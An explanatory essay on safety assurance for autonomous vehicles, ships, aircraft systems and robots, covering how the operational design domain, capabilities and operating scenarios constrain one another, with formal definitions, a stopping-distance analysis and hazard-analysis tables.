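# How operational domain, capabilities and scenarios depend on one another in safety-critical autonomous systems

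## Background: why safety is claimed only for a stated context

An autonomous system is a machine that can make decisions without direct human control. Early examples include the driverless trains of London's Docklands Light Railway, and later ones include driverless cars, delivery robots, uncrewed ships and insulin pumps that set their own infusion rate. Most of these machines can hurt people, so their makers have to argue that they are safe before deploying them, and that argument always concerns a particular use. The same shuttle bus may be safe on a fixed route in daylight at 25 mph but dangerous on a motorway at night.

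Engineers describe that use in three parts, which together make up the operating context. The operational design domain (ODD) covers the conditions of place, weather, light, traffic and time. The autonomous capabilities are the tasks the system can perform without human control, along with their known limits. The operating scenarios are the sequences of actions and events the system may go through in its environment.

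### Safety as a claim about a context

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) writes, "Context-free safety is impossible to argue." Kelly's example is a house brick, which is harmless in a wall but can kill if it falls from a scaffold. We therefore can't say whether the brick is safe without specifying where it is and what is happening to it.

Nancy Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) uses the same idea to distinguish safety from reliability. A gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, but firing it is safe only in the desert. The distinction is less clear for sensors, whose reliability can also depend on their surroundings. A laser that works well among brick walls, for example, may miss a translucent door. Still, the gun example shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the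 combined reliability of a system's parts as its safety. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) gives an example closer to autonomous systems, in which the same humanoid robot could assist residents in a retirement home or work in a factory. The hazards and the measures against them would differ between the two settings.

Engineers set out such claims in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Looking back at Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail accident, Kelly found that safety standards had existed and people had not been wholly ignorant of the dangers, but the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate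 that they had thought about safety systematically. Operators had been able to claim safety by complying with the regulator's codes, but regulators then required them to make the safety argument themselves.

Kelly holds that a safety case needs both argument and evidence. An argument is unfounded without evidence, but some safety cases contain hundreds of pages of fault analysis and never explain how it bears on the safety objectives. A company can therefore have a document titled "Safety Case" without having a safety case. The document's scope section states what the argument includes and excludes and how long the system should last, and the rest of the document holds only within those limits.

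This approach now extends to driverless cars across much of the world. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a safety-case approach as their foundation. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley Austin's summary of the draft before its adoption, the required description of the ODD includes geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. Sidley also notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds.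 The safety claim therefore depends mainly on the manufacturer's argument, which applies only within the ODD.

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy offers one of the fuller treatments of the operating context in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). SACE sets out an eight-stage process for building an autonomous system's safety case alongside the system itself. The university first issued it on 29 July 2022 and revised it on 27 July 2026, mainly in the stage on verification. It covers development up to deployment, but not the management of safety in service or the added problems of several systems working together, and it takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. SACE is voluntary, and there was little record of its use as of 2024. McDermid and colleagues, four of whom also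 wrote SACE, said then that engineers had more experience with York's companion method for machine-learning components. They also conceded that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a safety case needs.

### When no human is there to handle the unexpected

Cars with drivers and aircraft with pilots also have a context of safe use, but a gap in its description does less damage because a person is there to deal with whatever the engineers left out. Leveson observes that designers keep people in systems they could automate, partly because people can be resourceful when a hazard arises. McDermid and colleagues give the example of driving from York to London. Nobody specifies that task in full, and the driver fills in the details on the way, using an understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. Without a driver, a machine that lacks this understanding has to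 decide those details.

Osborne and Hawkins conclude in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that developers need greater confidence, before operation begins, that they understand all the hazardous scenarios. They also concede that completely defining the context may be intractable in an open world. Hawkins and colleagues agree that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. If a scenario falls inside the ODD but is missing from the list, developers will not have analysed it or protected against it, and there is no driver to respond. The Docklands trains avoid much of this difficulty because physical controls limit people's access to the tracks and a signalling system governs the traffic. Their good safety record is therefore limited evidence that an autonomous car would be safe in a city.

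Keeping a human supervisor in reserve is a doubtful remedy for a poorly described context. McDermid and colleagues suggest that cars which share control with a driver may carry higher risks than cars which need no driver, because it is difficult to supervise automation and to hand control back and forth. This is a judgement, which they do not support with figures. If they are right, developers still need to describe the context properly when a human supervises the system.

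### Conditions, abilities and situations

SAE J3016, a widely used classification of driving automation, gives the standard definition of an ODD: the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving automation system or one of its features. The British Standards Institution (BSI) repeats this definition in its vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a fixed geographical area, only in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Engineers disagree about what else belongs in an ODD. The York researchers prefer the term "operational domain model" for a similar idea that also covers systems other than cars.

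Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined operating conditions and detects when those conditions no longer hold. They should also show that it then hands control to a driver or reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop. If developers cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the conditions they first chose, they may have to narrow them.

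An autonomous capability consists of a task and its limits. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot that delivers small packages but cannot load or unload them, so it depends on a person to load it safely. A description of the robot's capability should include this limit as well as the ability, because the limit marks where human responsibility begins. A capability may also be available only some of the time, as with a car that drives itself only in traffic jams and under defined conditions.

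A scene is a snapshot, such as an office corridor with furniture and artificial light, a robot, and the staff who also use the corridor. An operating scenario starts from a scene and develops over time through actions and events. In the York example, the robot and a member of staff approach a right-angled corner from opposite directions. A photograph of the corridor might show nothing wrong, because the danger arises in the next few seconds. The standards body ASAM notes that which scenarios matter depends on the ODD. A low-speed shuttle on fixed urban routes will meet pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a system confined to divided motorways in dry weather will face different situations.

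### From sensing to harm

To find out how an autonomous system could cause harm, engineers need a model of how it works. McDermid and colleagues use a four-step cycle.

1. **Sense.** Instruments measure properties of the environment. A barometer, for instance, measures air pressure.
2. **Understand.** Software derives more abstract properties from the measurements. It can calculate altitude from air pressure, after correcting for temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and derived properties together form the system's world model.
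3. **Decide.** The system selects a course of action that serves its purpose.
4. **Act.** It moves, switches on a light or picks a raspberry. The action changes the environment, and the cycle begins again with new measurements.

The verbs are engineering shorthand and imply no comprehension. The line between understanding and deciding can also be hard to draw. In the York guidance, detecting an object ahead of a robot counts as understanding, while choosing to slow down or steer around it counts as deciding. Similarly, when a medical device classifies a patient's vital signs, that is understanding, and when it raises the dose or leaves it unchanged, that is a decision. Leaving the dose unchanged can also do harm by delaying treatment.

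Leveson defines a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss. For autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues describe hazards as hazardous scenarios, each combining an operating scenario, a state of the environment and a decision. In one of their examples, a car approaches a roundabout and enters while a cyclist is on the roundabout to its right. The car could not hit the cyclist if the roundabout were empty or the car waited.

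This description leaves out the contents of the car's world model, because an error there is a possible cause of the hazardous scenario, not part of it. Analysts still use such errors to look for hazardous scenarios. They compare the real state of the environment with the state the world model might hold, and consider each decision the system could make. This turns up cases that are easy to overlook. For example, if the world model contains a cyclist who is not there, the car may stop for no visible reason, and the vehicle behind may hit it.

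### The shuttle with a failed sensor

Osborne and Hawkins combine these ideas in the example of an autonomous shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks. The shuttle's front LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails, and the question is how serious that failure is.

To answer, a safety analyst needs more than complete knowledge of the sensor. The analyst must also know what the shuttle is going to do; what it will interact with on the way, such as the road layout, other vehicles, people and the weather; and which situations can arise, such as a junction with crossing traffic or a pedestrian crossing. If the shuttle is standing at the terminal with its doors open, the failure delays the passengers by a few minutes. If it is nearing a pedestrian crossing and its remaining forward sensors work poorly in rain, it might slow down and carry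 on when the weather is dry, but in a downpour the same fault could leave a person on the crossing undetected. The weather can change during a trip, so an answer that was correct at the terminal may be wrong by the time the shuttle reaches the car park.

Osborne and Hawkins criticize existing methods for tending to specify conditions, capabilities and scenarios separately, and they propose an iterative method for developing them together. The shuttle example supports their criticism, at least as a matter of logic. Even if the list of sensors, the map of the airport and the catalogue of traffic situations were all accurate, an analyst who read only one of them would misjudge the fault.

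This dependence has three consequences. First, the three descriptions constrain one another. An airport that wants its shuttle to run at night needs one that can detect people in the dark, and must then consider scenarios that never arise by day. Second, a change such as a cheaper sensor or a new stop can alter all three descriptions and weaken evidence that engineers gathered for the old ones. Third, the reasons for decisions need to be recorded. An engineer who wants to extend the route some years later has to know why the ODD ended where it did, and the people who chose that limit may have left.

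## What belongs in the description of the domain

An engineer who wants to extend the airport shuttle's route must first know exactly what the existing ODD permits. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the international standard for describing an ODD. It mainly concerns vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, since a car that could drive anywhere would have an unlimited ODD.

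### How an ODD is written

ISO sorts operating conditions into three groups. Scenery elements have a fixed location, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the things that move, including the automated vehicle. A bridge that opens for boats counts as scenery because its location stays fixed when its state changes.

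Each group branches into finer attributes. Scenery, for example, includes drivable areas, which have a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface. Developers may add attributes that the standard lacks, but they have to put each one in the right place in the hierarchy, justify it and provide an objective way to measure it. *Operational Design Domain*, by Hedhli and Jouve in France, proposes a similar tree with three levels.

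The ODD then sets out which values the developers permit and which they exclude. A short specification for the airport shuttle might look like this, with values chosen for illustration:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Mapped roads between the terminal and the car parks | Everywhere else |
| Road type | Local roads, parking areas | Motorways, slip roads |
| Junctions | Intersections | Roundabouts |
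| Rainfall | None, or less than 2.5 mm/h | 2.5 mm/h or more |
| Snowfall | None | Any |
| Lighting | Daylight, or night with street lighting | Unlit roads at night |
| Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Airside vehicles such as aircraft tugs |
| Shuttle's speed | Up to 40 km/h in the dry, 25 km/h in rain | Anything faster |

The rainfall figure comes from ISO's example of a system that can handle only light rain. The number is necessary because listing a high-level attribute also includes everything under it in the ODD, so listing only "rainfall" would include heavy rain. Likewise, everything inside a listed zone belongs to the ODD unless the developer explicitly excludes it.

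The speed row is conditional because the permitted speed depends on another attribute. In a similar example from ISO, a car may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A limit can also apply to duration, such as a maximum of two minutes of heavy rain.

No list of attributes can cover everything on a real road, so ASAM treats completeness as relative to the list. The list may have gaps, but the ODD must place every attribute on it either inside or outside the boundary. Software can check this if the ODD is in a suitable format, such as OpenODD 1.0.0 (ASAM, 2025), which can represent the same rules in a text file or a spreadsheet. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains* (2025) uses a configuration language called Pkl for the same purpose, partly so that developers can link tests to operating conditions. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) is a guide to applying ISO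 34503. Its 2020 predecessor was a list of attributes that fed into that standard.

### The ODD and the actual road

The table describes the conditions the engineers designed the shuttle for, which may differ from those at the airport. ASAM calls the actual conditions the operational domain. ISO uses that term more broadly, for any set of operating conditions, including artificial ones for testing. It also defines a target operational domain (the conditions in which people expect the system to operate) and a current operational domain (the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment).

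If the airport wants year-round service, its target domain includes snow, although the shuttle's ODD does not. If rain is falling at 4 mm/h, the current domain is outside the ODD, even though the airport wants the shuttle to run in such weather. An engineer who confused the target domain with the ODD would be claiming that the shuttle is designed for all the conditions in which the airport wants it to run.

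The ODD is easily confused with the current and target operational domains. The European FAME project's taxonomy (2025) lists "current operational domain" and "target operational domain" as synonyms for the ODD. If they were synonyms, nobody could say that current conditions had moved outside the ODD. ISO is not entirely consistent about how the target relates to the ODD. It first says the target is often larger than the ODD, and soon afterwards says the ODD can generally be expected to contain the whole target. It then allows for both cases and calls for extra risk measures where the target is larger.

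ASAM specifies that an automated driving feature has only one ODD, so a motorway feature that works by day and by night has a single ODD that includes both. A vehicle with several features can have several ODDs.

### Whether an ODD may limit the vehicle itself

The speed row in the table is controversial because a speed limit restricts what the shuttle does, whereas rain and roundabouts are part of its surroundings. Czarnecki would allow it. As Osborne and Hawkins report, he holds that an ODD may limit the environment, the system's behaviour and the state of the vehicle, and may also reflect the requirements of a particular driving feature.

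Osborne and Hawkins disagree. They assign limits on behaviour and state to the safety requirements and hold that an ODD should not contain traces to requirements. They give each point only a sentence, but the rest of their method suggests a reason. Developers describe the domain so that analysts can look for hazards in it, and the safety requirements come from that analysis. A speed limit for wet roads is one such requirement. If the ODD already contains it, analysts may take the limit for granted instead of establishing it, and never ask what happens when the shuttle goes too fast.

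They also think the term has become too confused to support a safety argument. They list six published definitions, which range from everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road to the domain over which it can operate safely. Their operational domain model is meant as a fresh start. It is a diagram of an operational part, which covers the times and durations of operation and any restrictions, and a domain part, which covers the surroundings.

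ISO's practice is closer to Czarnecki's. It classes the vehicle as a dynamic element, treats a wet-weather speed limit as a relation between ODD attributes, and has an annex on "operational design conditions" that includes factors internal to the vehicle. This makes practical sense because, if the shuttle is safe in light rain at 25 km/h but not at 40 km/h, the statement "light rain is permitted" is true only when the speed is specified.

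The operational domain model does include some limits on behaviour. Osborne and Hawkins's office robot may not enter stairways or toilets, and this restriction is in the model because the customer imposed it. Keeping a wheeled robot away from stairs would also be a sensible safety requirement, so whether the rule belongs in the model depends on who asked for it rather than on what it restricts.

The choice affects how engineers trace changes. If better tyres allow the shuttle to travel at 30 km/h in rain, then on Czarnecki's view the ODD has changed, and test engineers and regulators have to deal with a new version even though the airport is the same. On Osborne and Hawkins's view, the domain model stays the same and one requirement changes, which makes the extent of the change easier to see.

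A Czarnecki-style ODD has the advantage, however, if the airport asks for a service in heavier rain, because an engineer who edits the rainfall row will find the wet-weather speed limit in the same document. With a separate domain model, the engineer can find the speed limit quickly only if a colleague has recorded a trace link, a connection between the rainfall entry and the requirement, and kept it up to date. Osborne and Hawkins require developers to reassess the whole operating context after any change to it, which should catch a missed speed limit but takes more work.

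Osborne and Hawkins's separation seems better for hazard analysis because it keeps the question apart from the answer. It also makes good trace links essential, and they had tried it on only one application. ASAM's list of what users want from an ODD format covers both kinds of change. Development engineers want to trace requirements to the conditions in the ODD, and data scientists want to compare two versions to see which scenarios have entered or left.

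### Ships and aircraft

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted a broader description. Under its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), an autonomous cargo ship should have an operational envelope, which describes the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. The envelope includes the area of operation, traffic, the environment, the ship's functions and the division of tasks between people and automation.

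Each autonomous or remotely operated system on the ship also has its own ODD, which covers internal events such as component failure as well as outside conditions such as wind speed and wave height. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope, IMO calls this a degraded state.

The code is voluntary for now. IMO adopted it in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew*, 2026).

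The largest difference from road practice is that the description for a ship includes the division of tasks between people and automation, whereas ISO leaves the role of a human driver or dispatcher out of the ODD. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) gives three reasons for including it. A large ship is expensive and can do great damage, so it is worth paying people on shore to supervise it. Ships also move slowly enough, and usually have enough room, for an operator to understand a situation and step in. Finally, automation cannot reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do, so an autonomous ship may be safe in dense traffic only when an operator is at the controls. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* also adds this division of tasks to the ODD, along with system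 configurations and the transitions between states.

A description that includes people also has to change when their work changes. In IMO's example, regulators have approved a remote operations centre to control one ship, and the centre takes on a second. The first ship and the sea have not changed, but the approval may need review because the operators now have more to do. An ODD that covered only the ship's surroundings would not include this extra work.

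The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also extends the ODD to any AI-based system, and so to a single machine-learning component, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026). The paper divides an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. Engineers can often state the ranges easily, but may find it almost impossible to define the relationships in advance.

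A machine-learning component needs a careful description of its inputs. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that conventional software needs one too if it has to operate in an open environment. The paper treats the further question of whether the training data cover those inputs as specific to machine learning.

### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames much of the confusion on the lack of a clear definition of the operational domain. Shakeri considers even the common phrase "ODD taxonomy" a mistake, because ISO's attributes can describe any road, whereas an ODD belongs to a particular system and changes with its sensors. Shakeri also criticizes Czarnecki for introducing vague extra terms such as "operational world model". The same criticism could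 apply to the term "operational domain model".

Shakeri's remedy is to define the terms as sets. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the operational domain (OD) contains every combination of them:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

In a worked example from Shakeri, in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, a road can be a motorway, regional or rural, and the time can be day or night. The operational domain therefore has six members. A car on a regional road by day has the current operational domain (regional, day), which is one of the six. An ODD is a subset of the six, such as the single combination (motorway, day). With continuous attributes such as speed, the ODD may have infinitely many members, so developers need a finite list of statements to pick them out. Shakeri calls that list the ODD specification, and gives this example:

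(road type = motorway) and (pedestrian present = false) and (speed < 60 km/h)

The vehicle is inside its ODD when the whole formula is true of its current conditions, which a monitoring program can check. Shakeri's English version permits speeds "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula excludes a speed of exactly 60 km/h.

Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work, but the notation's "and" and "not" can already express simple ones. The shuttle's wet-weather limit becomes "not (raining and faster than 25 km/h)". A rule that permits two minutes of heavy rain is harder to express, because the formula applies to a single moment.

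Omitted attributes are a more serious problem. Under what Shakeri calls the permissive assumption, a specification permits every value of any attribute it does not mention. One developer might leave out smoke because the vehicle's sensors work well in it, and another might forget it. Their specifications would be the same, so a later engineer could not tell whether the developer had considered smoke.

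Sets can also show whether a change goes beyond what regulators have approved. Rødseth and colleagues observed that most guidelines tied approval to a ship's area of operation, so moving the ship could require a costly new approval. They reduced the 20 legs and port operations of a return voyage between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim to six general use cases. Each use case has ranges for variables such as traffic density and the depth of water under the keel. For each function, such as navigation, the envelope assigns every state within those ranges to automation, to people or to both.

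If every use case in a new area falls within the ranges of an approved one, the new operation is a subset of the old, and in principle the approval carries over. This works only if the variables capture everything that matters, because a new harbour could fall within the approved ranges and still contain a danger that none of the variables describes. Rødseth and colleagues say that researchers are still working on how to ensure completeness. IMO's operational envelope still includes the geographic area, so it does not go as far as they proposed.

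### Deriving the domain from data

All these methods need somebody who can say where the limits are, and for older or very complex systems there may be no such person. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center therefore derive the ODD from recorded data.

Their program, autoSAFE, starts with records of conditions that belong in the ODD and, where they exist, records of conditions that do not. Each record is a point in a space whose dimensions are parameters such as altitude and speed. The program sets some of the valid records aside and merges near-duplicates among the rest. It then surrounds each remaining point with a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition x, it combines the values of these functions into one score:

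α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − αₙ(x))

If two recorded points each contribute 0.5 and the others contribute nothing, the score is 0.75. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold.

Points with close neighbours get wide bells, which bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. If an excluded record scores too high, the program narrows the bell that contributes most to the score, and repeats this until every excluded record scores low enough. Finally, it uses the records it set aside to choose the threshold, aiming to reject no more than a chosen share, such as 10%, of future valid records from the same source.

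Christensen and colleagues first tested autoSAFE on artificial domains with known boundaries. They compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. On a banana-shaped domain, autoSAFE's region scored 0.775 for overlap with the true domain, where 1 is a perfect match, and the hull scored 0.338. On a ring, the hull scored slightly higher, 0.898 against 0.892, but its errors lay further from the true boundary.

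Other statistical methods came much closer to matching autoSAFE's accuracy, so repeatability is a stronger argument for it than accuracy. The same records produce the same region in any order. The program did badly on a five-dimensional domain with sparse data. With a fixed threshold and the default rule for the width of the bells, the overlap was at most 0.029, although a different width setting raised it to as much as 0.591.

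The aviation test used preliminary versions of a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The program built the two ODDs from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, and the researchers compared each with a known ODD at a million test points. More than 99% of the points the program placed inside the ODD belonged there. Accepting every point would have given 79% and 74%. But at the calibrated threshold, the program recognised only 59% of the points that belonged in the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those that belonged in the horizontal system's.

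Those misses are consistent with the 10% limit, because it applies to new records that resemble the old ones, and many of the test points lay in parts of the known ODD that the recorded flights had not covered. In a further test, the researchers cut a region out of the vertical system's ODD. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points in that region. autoSAFE accepted 4.2% when it had no records of excluded conditions and 0.55% when it had them.

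Making an ODD too small is usually safer than making it too large, although it may rule out a useful service. Unsafe conditions among the supposedly valid records are a greater danger. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe, so any such condition stays inside the ODD. They offer the result as one piece of evidence in a safety case and as a supplement to expert judgement. Experts are also still needed to explain the limits, because the only explanation the method provides for a derived altitude limit may be that the recorded data ended there.

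## How each description constrains the other two

A developer can classify every attribute of an ODD correctly and still overstate where the vehicle can work. The ODD states where a vehicle should work, but whether it does depends on its abilities and on what happens around it. Nolte and colleagues note that the ODD and the specification of a vehicle's behaviour limit each other, and that each can give developers a reason to extend the other. Operating scenarios are a third description, and each of the three affects the other two, giving six directions of influence.

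### Six directions of influence

The domain determines which scenarios can arise. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without driver input. Drivers may activate them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. These restrictions remove zebra crossings, cyclists at junctions and most head-on encounters from the analysis.

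Restricting an ODD to motorways doesn't exclude every pedestrian. A driver whose car has broken down may be walking along the motorway, and the regulation still requires the system to anticipate risks from pedestrians. Shakeri's motorway formula shows how easily a developer can miss this case. The formula requires that no pedestrian be present, but the written description of the same ODD covers motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited". The stranded driver is therefore a scenario inside the ODD as described, and the car has to handle it. Under the formula, however, the car leaves its ODD when the driver appears, so an analyst who works from the formula may never study the encounter.

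The domain also determines which abilities the vehicle needs. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, the domain model has to include people, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend listing children and adults separately because the differences between them affect safety. Once children are on the list, developers have to ask whether the shuttle can detect a toddler standing just in front of the bumper, which they might not think to ask if the list only said "people".

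Abilities limit the domain that developers can claim. Under the York guidance, a system must be able to perform its tasks safely throughout the domain, so developers must narrow the domain if even one ability is too weak in any permitted condition. No single sensor on Osborne and Hawkins's office robot detected every test object in all lighting, so a robot that relied on one of them could not have a domain that covered the office at all hours.

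New abilities also create new scenarios. According to RDW's *ALKS*, a page from the Dutch vehicle authority, the first version of the lane-keeping regulation covered driving in one lane at up to 60 km/h, while the later version allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. A car that changes lanes has to detect fast cars coming up behind in the next lane, which pose little risk to a car that stays in its own. It may have to give up the lane change halfway and return, so the regulation now defines an "aborted lane change".

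Stopping can create a dangerous scenario. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in the road and on streetcar tracks. The workshop concluded that simply stopping is not always the safest way for a system to fail.

Scenarios can expose gaps in both of the other descriptions. In a hypothetical case from Nolte and colleagues, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from between two of them. The ODD already includes straight city streets, parking lanes, stationary vehicles and pedestrians, but it doesn't mention occluded areas, where a parked vehicle can hide a person. The list of required abilities includes responding to vulnerable road users, but the car must also respond to those it cannot yet see. If the car uses machine learning to perceive its surroundings,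 adding occluded areas to the ODD also means that the training data must contain labelled examples of them.

### A consistency condition

If we treat the ODD as a set of conditions, as Shakeri does, we can state what it takes for the three descriptions to fit together. Let D be the set of conditions in the ODD and T the tasks the system performs. S(D, T) is then the set of all scenarios that can arise when the system performs those tasks under those conditions. For a scenario s and a condition c that occurs during it, let N(s, c) be the abilities the scenario needs and A(c) the abilities the system has. The descriptions are consistent if

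N(s, c) ⊆ A(c) for every s in S(D, T) and every c that occurs during s

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so every scenario that the domain and the tasks allow must require only abilities that the system has under those conditions.

The airport shuttle's ODD permits night driving under street lights and includes pedestrians. One scenario in S(D, T) is a traveller crossing the road at night, which requires the shuttle to detect a person under street lighting early enough to stop. If the shuttle can detect people early enough only by day, the condition fails. Developers can restore it in three ways. Removing night driving from the ODD changes D and shortens the hours of service. Fitting a better sensor changes A and makes the vehicle more expensive. Choosing a route that avoids places where people cross changes T and makes passengers walk further.

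The condition is only useful if the abilities are specific. "Detects pedestrians" is too vague to compare with what a scenario requires. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) defines a competency as a behaviour together with its ODD context and the criteria for judging it. Its example is a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a target gap of two seconds. An engineer can test this competency and see that it does not cover snow.

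A new ability can break a condition that used to hold. Giving a lane-keeping car the ability to change lanes expands A, but it also expands T, because the car now has another task. S(D, T) then includes aborted lane changes and fast traffic from behind, which may require abilities the car lacks. A developer who compares only the old and new lists of abilities will see the added ability but not any that are still missing.

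The condition is also much easier to refute than to confirm. One scenario that needs an ability the system lacks refutes it, but nobody can list every scenario on an open road. SACE therefore asks developers to argue separately that the system can perform its tasks safely throughout the domain and that they have identified the relevant scenarios completely and correctly, which is the more uncertain claim.

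### How fast is safe?

Stopping distance is a case in which engineers can check the condition with arithmetic. A car travelling at speed v covers the distance vt during its reaction time t, and then v²/(2a) while it brakes at a constant rate a. If an object is approaching at speed u, it covers u(t + v/a) by the time the car has stopped. The total distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2a) + u(t + v/a)

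The car can stop in time if d is no greater than the distance at which its sensors reliably detect the object. Suppose that distance is 60 m, the reaction time is 0.5 s and the brakes can slow the car at 4 m/s² on a dry road. For a stationary obstacle, u is zero and the equation becomes 0.5v + v²/8 = 60, so the highest safe speed is 20 m/s. The other results below come from changing one or two of these numbers.

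| Situation | What changed | Description that changed | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, stationary obstacle | – | – | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Wet road | Braking falls to 2 m/s² | Domain | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Approaching object | Object moves at 5 m/s | Scenario | 15.6 m/s (56 km/h) |
| Weaker sensor | Range falls to 40 m | Capability | 16 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Wet road and approaching object | Both of the above | Domain and scenario | 10.3 m/s (37 km/h) |

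In the wet-road example, developers added a condition to the domain. The brakes are the same but less effective on a wet road, which is why the notation is A(c) rather than A. Rain may also shorten the range of the sensors. If it cut the range to 40 m, the one new entry in the ODD would have weakened both braking and sensing, and the limit would fall to 11.7 m/s.

The last row of the table shows why separate analyses are not enough. One engineer might calculate a maximum safe speed of 14.5 m/s for wet roads, another might calculate 15.6 m/s for approaching objects, and their manager might adopt the lower figure. At 14.5 m/s on a wet road, the car needs the full 60 m to stop, and the object covers almost 39 m in the meantime, so they would collide while the car was still moving.

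The same formula applies to Nolte and colleagues' hidden pedestrian. If a parked van hides the person until the car is 10 m away, the highest safe speed on a dry road is about 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h. A sensor with a longer range would not raise this speed, because the van blocks its view.

The same reasoning appears in the UN lane-keeping regulation. The manufacturer declares a maximum speed for the best conditions, and the system selects a maximum operational speed for current conditions, which depends on both the sensors and the environment. The detection range must also allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime, so a manufacturer can't use the figure for a new sensor. With the braking and reaction time of the example, raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h increases the detection range a car needs to stop for a stationary obstacle from about 43 m to 181 m. According to a session report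 on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party heard about ways to adapt speed when braking or detection deteriorates. It also heard about collisions with wrong-way drivers, who can meet a car head-on even on a divided motorway.

The formula assumes constant braking on a straight path, with no steering around the object. It also assumes that the system brakes as soon as it detects something, but a real system has to choose among several actions and may choose badly.

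### From decision points to hazardous scenarios

SACE has a procedure for analysing such choices. Analysts first define where a scenario starts and ends, then break it into steps. At some steps the system needs information, which the analysts write as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle in the robot's planned path. At others, called decision points, it must select an action. The analysts then use the domain model to find the steps at which the system interacts with its surroundings, including people and things unrelated to the task. For an office robot delivering a parcel, these include visitors and other robots.

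At each decision point, the analysts combine the real state of the environment, the state in the system's world model and the options available. Hawkins and colleagues apply this to a robot with an object in its path, which can continue as before, continue more slowly, change its path or stop and wait.

| Object in the path? | Object in the world model? | Continue as before | Continue more slowly | Change path | Stop and wait |
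|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | Not possible | Possible obstruction |
| No | No | Safe | – | – | – |

Slowing down only makes the collision less severe, because the robot stays on the same path. The robot can't change path to avoid an object that its world model doesn't contain. Stopping may leave the robot in somebody's way, as with the robotaxis on the streetcar tracks.

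Two yes-or-no states and four options give 16 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues print an extract of nine, which omits the case of an object that exists only in the world model, such as the imaginary cyclist at the roundabout.

The analysts identify the hazardous scenarios by picking out the harmful outcomes. A hazardous scenario does not include the world model, so both collisions in the "continue as before" column count as one scenario, in which the robot is following a planned path, a static object is in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The repair still depends on whether the robot detected the object. If it did, engineers need to correct how it makes decisions. If it did not, they need to improve its sensing or the software that interprets the measurements.

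The domain also affects how severe the outcome is. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the robot might bruise or cut an adult but break a small child's bones. On a wet floor, its wheels may slip after it has decided to slow down, so it hits the object faster than expected. An analyst who recorded "less severe collision" in the table could therefore be wrong about a corridor with a wet floor.

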